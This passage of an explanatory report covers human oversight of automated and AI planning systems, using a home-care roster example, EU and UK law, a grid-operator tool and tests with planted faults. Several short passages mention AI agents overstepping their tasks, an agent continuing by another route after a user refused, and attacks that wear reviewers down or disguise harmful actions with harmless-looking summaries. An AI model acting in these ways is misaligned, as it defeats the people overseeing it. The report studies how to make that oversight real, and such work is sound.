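The wording of a request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, they had approved a request that showed a command but not what it would do to their files. Similarly, a coordinator who reads "Move visit 14 to route 3?" sees the change but not its consequences. She could judge "Mrs Dahl's wound dressing will start 15 minutes late" much more easily.

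Approving fewer steps in advance doesn't necessarily mean less supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. With the same increase in experience, the share of steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That works if the user is watching and can undo the damage, but a coordinator can't undo an insulin injection once it has been given.

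Setting rules beforehand doesn't reliably solve the problem of routine approval either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who reviewed an agent's actions one by one with people who first wrote their own rules for what it could do. The first group approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Among the first 94 participants, the share of these actions blocked was 25 percentage points lower for those who wrote rules. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points).

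*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests, or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

Even a refusal may not achieve what the person intended. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, after which the agent continued in a different way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Similarly, if a coordinator rejects Amir for Mrs Berg's visit because she is afraid of strangers, the solver may assign another carer she has never met. The log would record a rejection and a new plan, even though the new plan has the same problem.

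## What does the law require of the person who decides last?

A coordinator who approves a roster without reading it probably breaks none of the European rules on AI and automated decisions. Those rules impose duties on the company that supplies the software and the organisation that uses it, and the organisation must choose, train and equip the person who decides last. The coordinator still owes her employer reasonable care, as she would with a roster planned by hand.

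The four most important sets of rules are the EU's AI Act, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | What they cover | What a person's involvement changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Will apply to workplace systems from 2 December 2027 | Systems with a purpose on the Act's high-risk list | It doesn't take a system off the list, and listed systems must have human oversight |
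| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Real involvement takes a decision outside the article |
| UK Act, section 80 | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Meaningful involvement takes a decision outside these rules |
| Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 | Platforms that organise people's work | A person must take the most damaging decisions |

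### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 concerns design. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to deliver a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
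- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

For roster software, the first item could mean telling the coordinator that the solver does not take into account meals after insulin. The last could mean providing a button that stops the software from sending out new rosters while carers keep their current one.

The item on automation bias requires only awareness. This may achieve little, since the AI-trained physicians still reasoned worse after receiving wrong advice. The Act requires more when people are identified at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, whereas a roster needs only one overseer.

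Article 26 of the Act applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty could cover outdated visit lengths. Employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the system.

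The article doesn't define competence. The former hotel manager could complete a course on the software, receive full authority to change rosters and still miss the insulin fault. Whether he counts as competent may depend on which risks the service expects him to catch.

### What the digital omnibus postponed

These duties do not yet bind anyone who plans rosters. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then, standards bodies had published only one of the standards that suppliers need, the one on quality management.

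The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception. A private home care service could therefore keep using old software without these duties, while a municipal service with the same software would eventually have to comply.

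Organisations already have a weaker duty, in force since February 2025, to attend to their staff's "AI literacy", meaning their understanding of the AI they work with. The omnibus softened this duty too. Organisations previously had to ensure sufficient literacy and now must support its development, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Which planning systems are high-risk

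Annex III, the high-risk list, covers particular uses in eight areas. For people already in work, the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes systems intended to make decisions on the terms of work, promotion or dismissal. It also includes systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", or that monitor and evaluate workers.

Most logistics and production systems do none of this. They decide which order goes on which machine, how many valves to buy or which road a lorry takes, and do not evaluate people. Exceptions outside employment include the dispatch of emergency services, which is on the list, and radiotherapy planning software, which may come under the rules for medical devices.

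Whether a system is high-risk depends less on the sector than on the data it uses and its purpose. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a retail or logistics company whose software assigns shifts using punctuality, refused shifts and ratings from customers and managers. The best performers get the most important shifts, while others may get fewer shifts and lower variable pay. This system is high-risk, but a courier company's software that tracks parcels and reports possible errors only to the employee in charge is not. An app that tells couriers where demand will be high is not high-risk either, provided they can ignore the tip without any penalty or record.

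The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain these examples. Availability, a required professional accreditation and distance from the job are neutral criteria, unless they stand in for something like ethnicity. Punctuality, responsiveness and performance ratings count as personal traits or characteristics. Lawyers still cited the guidelines as a draft in November 2026, so the details may change.

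The draft counts a system as making decisions even if a person formally decides, provided that person relies significantly on its output, so a supplier can't avoid the high-risk category by adding an approval button. There are exemptions for minor roles, such as performing a narrow procedural task, preparing for an assessment, or improving work that a person has finished. A proposed roster goes beyond preparation because it is a specific recommendation. Software that marks errors in a coordinator's own roster might qualify as improving finished work, but it would not if it returned a substantially different roster.

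None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's reliability, health or performance at work.

A supplier might also argue that its optimiser isn't AI in the legal sense. *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance* (Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec, 2026) explains that the key criterion is inference. A spreadsheet that filters job candidates by years of experience applies a rule someone wrote, whereas a tool that learns from past hiring decisions infers how to rank them. A conventional roster solver falls between the two, because people write the goals and limits but the software works out the plan.

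### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without real human involvement, so an organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a person. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the article applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision about an individual, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that this is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

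In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how much a later human decision counts. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

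Michalsons reports that the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Under SCHUFA's reading, the article would not have applied to the agency because the agency made no decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

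The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a high approval rate alone can't settle whether it is. For a roster, a court would need to know what the coordinator looks at, whether she has other information, and what happens when she disagrees.

Article 22 may still change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that campaigners thought would weaken it. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change to Article 22. Negotiations were still going on when Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec discussed them, after the AI amendments had become law.

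### Meaningful involvement in the UK

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, even if a person is nominally in control. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but a minister can make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement.

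The same Act sets a much lower standard for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A coordinator who could have opened the roster but never did would meet this standard, but very likely not the ordinary one.

Failing the ordinary test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. An organisation in the UK may usually take significant decisions automatically if it informs the people affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. The rules are stricter when a decision uses sensitive data, such as health data. This could matter in home care, because a client's roster depends on information about insulin, wounds and operations. Moving a visit by ten minutes is hardly a significant decision, but cutting a client's daily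 visits from three to two might be.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for public bodies written with a law firm, says review must be timely, competent and meaningful rather than token. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, many employers told the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved. The ICO (2026) consulted on new guidance until 29 May.

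### Stronger rules for platforms

The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It would usually not cover an ordinary home care employer, but it could cover an app that families use to book carers.

The directive is more specific than the AI Act about the people who oversee such systems. Platforms must employ enough of them, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. These people are protected from dismissal and disciplinary measures for doing this work. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems' decisions affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives.

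A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account or to do similar harm. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions, and they can tell the reviewer about something that is missing from the data.

### Two versions of the home care roster

If the service's software assigns visits using only carers' qualifications, their availability and the distance to each client, the roster is not high-risk under the Commission's draft. It could become high-risk if the software also decided carers' regular hours or refused their leave, because these are terms of work. Article 22 probably doesn't apply to these visit assignments, since being sent to Mr Falk instead of Mrs Dahl rarely affects a carer significantly.

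This version could easily produce the badly timed insulin visit. The employment entry on the high-risk list protects carers from unfair treatment but does not cover clients' safety. Rules on care quality and negligence still apply, but the AI Act's oversight duties do not, even though a mistake could put a client in hospital.

Small additions to the software can change its classification. Some clients want a woman to help them wash, and the draft treats sex as a clear example of a personal characteristic. A rule that sends only women to these clients could therefore make the system high-risk, even though the rule is meant to respect the clients' wishes. The same could happen if the software learned that Eva finishes a visit in 25 minutes and Amir in 35, and used their speed to divide the work.

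Now suppose the service has the software combine lateness, client ratings and refused shifts into a reliability score, and offer the better-paid weekend shifts to the carers with the highest scores. Amir is often late because he works in the villages, where the schedule still allows no time for parking. His score falls, so he is offered fewer of the better-paid shifts and earns less.

This version closely resembles the Commission's example of a high-risk scheduler. It profiles carers, so no exemption is available, and the coordinator's approval does not change the classification. If the AI Act's duties apply to the system after December 2027, the service will have to appoint a competent overseer and tell carers about the system.

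Article 22 could already help Amir. If the loss of income is serious enough and the coordinator simply follows the scores, he can argue that the software made the decision. The SCHUFA ruling supports this argument, but that case involved a score passed from one company to another, and a court would have to apply its reasoning within a single service. If the coordinator looked into why he was late, found the missing allowance and gave him the shifts, the decision would be hers.

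### Does the law ask for something people cannot do?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies then do harm by making poor or controversial systems look acceptable, because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the person who has the final say.

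The experiments on wrong advice considerably support his first objection. But its strength depends on the task, because a coordinator who knows that a lift is broken can correct a roster that no amount of testing would have fixed. His second objection applies particularly well to Article 22, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer does not improve the decision.

Green would move the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could then review and approve the plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach as a remedy for the Act's reliance on overseers. The approach suits a city's home care department better than a private firm with five carers, which could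 hardly run its own experiments, though its supplier, with hundreds of customers, could run them.

The AI Act partly answers Green. Article 14 treats oversight as a protection against risks that remain after the supplier has met the other requirements, which include risk management, testing and accuracy. Article 26 adds the duties on competence and monitoring. Neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure whether overseers catch faults. But Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which a regulator could read as a demand for evidence. Until the missing standards appear, suppliers have little guidance on what would be enough.

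### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone, which Meyer applies to decision support. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology by shifting blame to the nearest person. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators misread the situation, and much of the blame fell on them.

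A green tick beside a roster could mislead a coordinator in the same way if it means only that the roster breaks no hard constraint. When the client with diabetes collapses, the log contains the coordinator's name and the time of her approval, but probably not the name of whoever decided that the software needed no rule about breakfast.

Putting legal duties on organisations helps the coordinator, because a regulator enforcing Article 26 would pursue the service and not her. But the service could still discipline her, and Articles 14 and 26 don't protect overseers as the platform directive does. The service could even use a competence duty against her by producing her training certificate and arguing that she should have noticed the fault.

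The duty can also help her. If she had ten minutes for 30 visits and no right to change the settings, she could argue that the service never gave her the authority and support that Article 26 requires. She could not make this argument about the simpler roster, because the requirement covers only high-risk systems, even though the service relies on her just as much there to notice the insulin.

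## How can an organisation make the last decision real and test whether it is?

A coordinator who has ten minutes to check 30 visits can spend 20 seconds on each. In that time she can notice that a visit has no carer, but she can't open a client's care plan and work out whether breakfast comes too long after the insulin. For her approval to be a real decision, the service has to give her enough time, relevant information, real alternatives and authority that she can use without being penalised later. It also needs a way to cover the next day's visits if she rejects the roster.

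### What the coordinator needs in order to say no

More time is simple to arrange but costs money every day. Ten more minutes on each of 250 working days adds up to about 42 hours a year. In its audit guide *Human review*, the ICO, the UK regulator, expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for each task. The guide sets no number of minutes, so the service has to find out how long a proper check takes. The EDPS checklist (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high, and allows lighter arrangements where it is low. The coordinator might therefore get half an hour on evenings when several clients come home from hospital, and ten minutes on quiet ones.

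The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), which summarised the EDPS's earlier report, lists the authority to act independently "without fear of repercussions". Managers can undermine this authority without forbidding overrides. If they judge the coordinator by her carers' travel time, every override that keeps a client's usual carer may count against her. The service could exclude well-founded overrides from that figure, but someone would have to read her reasons to decide which ones qualify.

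The coordinator also needs the facts relevant to the decision. A screen showing only what has changed since the same day last week would let her spend her ten minutes on perhaps eight visits instead of 30. This is safe only if last week's roster was sound.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a useful model from air traffic control of alternatives to accepting a recommendation. The controller can modify or override it, or ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it. If the risk is high, the controller can switch off particular functions for a while and work by hand, or call technical support. In home care, this could mean phoning a nurse about one visit, or planning one district by hand while the solver handles the rest.

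A coordinator can hardly reject a roster at five in the afternoon if the carers will then have none at seven the next morning. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback and on how long to use it while developers fix the problem. A home care service could keep last week's roster for the same weekday ready to adapt, with a list of the visits that cannot wait. Coordinators would have to practise using both, because they may lose the skill of planning by hand if they never do it.

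### Who owns a setting, and who writes down the changes?

Every weight, limit and default value needs a review date and a named owner who can change it. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a dispute over who this should be at a company using predictive maintenance, which is software that warns when a machine is likely to fail. Middle managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the warnings, because they feared other staff would alter the thresholds to give themselves less work. Machine operators objected that key users would be too far from the machines to judge.

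The alternative was to let the people who run and repair the machines try out a change. A team of experienced operators, foremen and specialist workshops would then decide whether to keep it, partly by checking it against past cases. Key users may be overloaded and act out of mistrust, while a team's decisions can be hard for outsiders to follow. Herrmann's evidence comes from interviews about possible arrangements, so it identifies likely problems but doesn't establish which arrangement works better.

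A home care service could make each setting the responsibility of someone with the knowledge it requires. Coordinators could try out new visit lengths for two weeks, and a nurse could be responsible for the rules on insulin and wounds. The manager should be responsible for the weight given to continuity, because it trades clients' comfort against travel costs.

Owners need to know what people have been correcting. The ICO expects a log of overrides and the reason for each, and Herrmann also recommends that staff comment on why they intervened. A useful entry would record the change, who made it, why, and when it ends. Without an end date, a lock that Mrs Berg needed for a few weeks could restrict rosters for years. Logging three changes an evening at 30 seconds each would take just over six hours a year.

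The larger risk is that staff stop writing honest reasons. A coordinator who thinks managers will use the log against her may pick the first reason on the list, or make fewer changes. None of the forecasting companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed had solved this problem. A coordinator has more reason to write a good entry if she has seen earlier entries lead to a correction.

### Warnings about unusual days

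The service could also warn the coordinator when a roster needs a closer look. In the *Engaging with AI* (2025) experiment, people who saw how confident the AI was became more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely to follow it when it was wrong. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes a design for power grids that alerts the operator in advance when the software has low confidence in its actions.

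A conventional roster solver produces no comparable figure, so the service would have to define unusual conditions itself, such as more than three hospital discharges in a day or a visit length that nobody has updated since an operation.

Each warning takes time, and false ones lead people to ignore the rest. At the company with predictive maintenance, every warning required an inspection at the machine. Herrmann reports that frequent false warnings burdened the operators and threatened their trust in the system, so the operators collected warnings and decided which were urgent. A service should therefore count how many of its warnings lead to a change, and also give each warning rule an owner.

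### Keeping the organisation in the loop

Herrmann and Pfeiffer developed the idea of "keeping the organization in the loop" from such cases. *Keeping the organization in the loop* (Herrmann, 2025) presents it as a complement to keeping a human in the loop. One person can correct tomorrow's plan, but usually cannot give herself more time, change a shared setting or decide who is responsible for a failed experiment.

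Their approach includes clear rules, backing from supervisors, a record of interventions, and regular discussion between staff and specialists. The organisation also tells others about changes that affect them, tests new settings before making them permanent, and reviews corrections that recur.

Herrmann describes a pump manufacturer whose software checks customers' pumps for signs of trouble. Electricians and mechatronic engineers interpret the signals with data analysts, because an unusual reading may not indicate a fault. The analysts also work with the software's developers, and weekly meetings help them improve it. This gives the people who understand pumps a regular way to reach those who can change the software.

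Suppose a coordinator has lengthened the first visits after a hospital stay 14 times in a month. At the monthly review, a nurse explains that these clients need 45-minute visits for the first two weeks. The administrator reruns last month's rosters with that rule and finds that it adds six hours of work. The manager accepts the extra hours, and the administrator enters the rule with the nurse as its owner. If the coordinator is still lengthening these visits a month later, the rule is wrong or has not reached the solver.

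A one-hour meeting of four people every month takes 48 working hours a year. That is a lot for a service with five carers, so it could meet only when the same reason appears in the log five times. The evidence for the whole approach is also limited. Herrmann presents his cases as possible variations, not best practice, and the managers he interviewed disagreed about how much organisational change AI needed.

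### A control room that offers several plans

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses several of these measures. Its operators check each evening whether any power lines are likely to overload the next day. They can often relieve a line by changing how lines connect inside substations, which costs far less than paying power stations to change their output. But the number of possible combinations is huge, even in the part of the grid TenneT started with, which has nine controllable substations.

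In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the software that TenneT built for this task. It calculates the line loads for the possible configurations, then looks for good sequences of configurations for the whole day. The goals include low loads, few switching operations and simple configurations. The software draws many sets of weights for these goals at random and finds the best few plans for each set, so a compromise like roster D, which never ranks first under any weights, can still appear.

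The software then groups similar plans and keeps about 20 to 30 that differ in which substations they switch and in what they achieve. A table shows the operator the highest load at each time of day, both in normal operation and if one component fails, along with the number of switching operations. The operator makes the final choice and may use information that was not available during the calculation.

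Offering this many plans, with a new set every day, risked overloading the operators, who had to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The full calculation could also take too long. In the first deployment, TenneT therefore used a fixed shortlist of plans and recalculated only the loads for each new day. The team could update the list about once a month, after evaluating new plans with the operators. The operators became familiar with the plans, but a fixed list may lack the best plan for an unusual day.

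Fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%, and the proposals were significantly better than the plans operators often considered. These results measure the quality of the plans, so TenneT can't tell from them how often an operator would notice a bad one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include Viebahn, argue that presenting evidence for and against several options helps reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that this kind of support takes more mental effort, and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

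Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) describe a later project in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*. They showed plans to operators at European grid companies and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They then turned the operators' objections into constraints in the system's settings, such as limits on switching and the need to coordinate with neighbouring grids.

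A home care service could do the same in an afternoon with ten computed rosters and two experienced coordinators. It should check each of the coordinators' answers before entering it as a hard constraint, because "I wouldn't send Amir there" may reflect a rule about qualifications or a preference that applied only last winter.

### Why an override count is not a test

After introducing these measures, the service still has to check whether the coordinator catches faults. If she changes no rosters for a month, the solver may have made no mistakes, or she may not have looked. Her confidence is not much better as evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for checking the work of AI agents. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

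Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with empirical tests of human oversight. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have completed a course, but not that anyone would press the button at the right moment. An empirical test measures whether people detect and correct wrong outputs. It costs more, requires expertise in study design, and may need repeating after a software update or a change of staff.

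Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with testing, for instance by testing where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that, in hindsight, an organisation could justify almost any form of oversight as the best possible one. Before the test starts, the service should therefore write down what result it would accept.

### How to run a test with planted faults

The service could take 60 old rosters that a nurse and an experienced coordinator have checked, and plant one fault in each of 20. The coordinator being tested would review all 60 on a copy of the system that cannot send anything to carers. She would have her usual screen and the usual ten minutes for each roster, so the reviews alone would take ten hours, done a few rosters at a time over several weeks. The tester would count the faults she catches and corrects, and the sound rosters she makes worse.

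The faults planted in a roster test should include omissions, such as a dropped rule that a client needs two carers, as well as inserted mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different errors. Litvak also did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely his errors resemble those in real papers. The service can measure false alarms with its 40 sound rosters, and can make its planted faults more realistic by copying them from its own complaints and incident reports.

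Suppose the coordinator gets these results:

| What she needs to know to catch the fault | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | Breakfast two hours after mealtime insulin | 1 of 5 |
| Clients and places | A wheelchair user who needs the broken lift at Mill Court | 5 of 5 |
| How the software works | A rule that never reached the solver | 1 of 5 |
| How visits affect each other | A swap that makes a later visit miss its time window | 5 of 5 |
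| All faults | | 12 of 20 |

She caught 12 of the 20 faults, or 60%, but the sample is small, so the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If her true rate were 36%, she would catch 12 or more in only about one in 40 such tests, and 12 or fewer would be just as rare if it were 81%. If she caught 60 out of 100 faults, the interval would narrow to about 50–70%, but a test that size with the same mix of rosters would take 50 hours.

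Someone who catches 20 out of 20 faults could still have a true catch rate as low as 83%, which means missing about one fault in six. Scores from small groups of faults are even less certain, since 1 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The low scores on nursing and software are therefore reasons to look further, and the service could ask her what she was thinking when she approved those rosters.

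If she also wrongly changed two of the 40 sound rosters, her rate of wrong changes would be 5%, with an interval from about 1% to 17%. The service needs both rates to judge whether her review is worthwhile. It must also estimate how often real rosters are faulty, because it chose the share of faulty rosters in the test.

### Time, trust and artificial conditions

The ICO lists "mystery shopping" as an option, where an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Staff may object that planted faults waste their time and feel like a trap. A coordinator who expects tricks may start changing sound rosters to be safe, or stop telling managers about her own mistakes.

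Other fields have dealt with these problems. In airport security, software adds pictures of fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener that the item was artificial as soon as they respond. The quick feedback limits the delay and makes the test useful as practice. Anthropic used paid testers to keep its planted commands away from customers. Litvak made his papers and errors public so that others could reuse them. A roster supplier could also build one set of test rosters for hundreds of customers.

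A home care service should not plant faults in live rosters, because a fault the coordinator missed could reach a client. It can announce the tests without saying which rosters contain faults, show her the results soon afterwards, and promise not to use them for discipline. These steps are sensible, but they make the test less like an ordinary evening. She will probably look harder than usual because she knows she is being watched and a third of the test rosters are faulty.

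Research in this field has the same weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most work on overseeing AI for being either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. The service can supplement its test with a record of faults found in real work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes such a record for AI companies, covering whether a person reviewed an output, which defects appeared later, how serious they were and how long they took to discover. In home care, complaints and incident reports could supply this information with little extra work, though the record would still miss faults that nobody notices.

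### Comparing outcomes with and without overrides

A planted-fault test measures whether the coordinator finds known faults, but not whether her changes improve the service. Comparing her rosters with the solver's could help measure that, but it is hard to do fairly. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) tested a grid solver on data from 71 past days in Germany. In simulation, the solver reduced the changes power stations had to make to their output by about 7%, compared with leaving the grid's connections alone. The study did not compare the solver's choices with the real operators' choices, because operators may have had better forecasts later in the day and the model left out some of the limits they worked under.

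Random assignment gives a fairer comparison, as in the experiments with discounts and vending machines. The service could randomly choose the evenings when the coordinator's optional changes, such as swaps to suit a client's preference, take effect. She must always be able to make changes for safety. The service should then compare late visits, complaints and carers' overtime rather than the solver's score, which would favour the solver.

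A small service would need a long time to learn anything this way. Suppose the number of late visits varies from day to day with a standard deviation of three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one late visit a day, the service would need about 140 days with the changes and 140 without. A supplier could collect that much data from 20 services in two weeks, if they agreed to take part and recorded late visits in the same way.

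### What to do when the coordinator misses too much

The remedy depends on which kinds of fault she missed. If she doesn't know how the software works, training is a reasonable first response, because an administrator can show her how to test whether a rule has reached the solver. The service should then test her again with new faults. A rise from 12 faults caught out of 20 to 16 would be only weak evidence that training had helped, because a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time even if training had changed nothing. If she missed faults that take nursing knowledge to spot, a short course is unlikely to teach her enough.

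The service could instead move the decision to someone with the right knowledge, or to an earlier point. A nurse could approve the visits that involve insulin before the solver plans the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining approval of single cases, monitoring, and review of overall results, depending on what is at stake. People who review overall results can cover many more cases, but they notice harm to individuals late. For a roster, the service could approve each medical visit individually, set up warnings for unusual days and review everything else monthly.

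If no available person can check part of the plan reliably, the service can take that part away from the solver. The nurse would fix the times of the eight medical visits by hand, and the solver would fit the other 22 around them. The routes would probably get longer. The nurse could also make mistakes, so her part needs testing too.

The remaining option is to stop claiming that a person decides. In a recruitment example from the ICO, a manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Only the first decision has meaningful human involvement. In the ICO's view, organisations may use such tools either to support people who are consistently and meaningfully involved, or to decide without them, with the legal safeguards this requires.

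A home care service that let the software decide would have to show that the rosters are safe without the coordinator's check. It could not show this for the insulin visits as long as the solver has no rule about breakfast. For the shopping visits, it could send out the roster automatically, tell clients that software planned it, and give them a number to call. The coordinator could then spend her ten minutes on the people who call.
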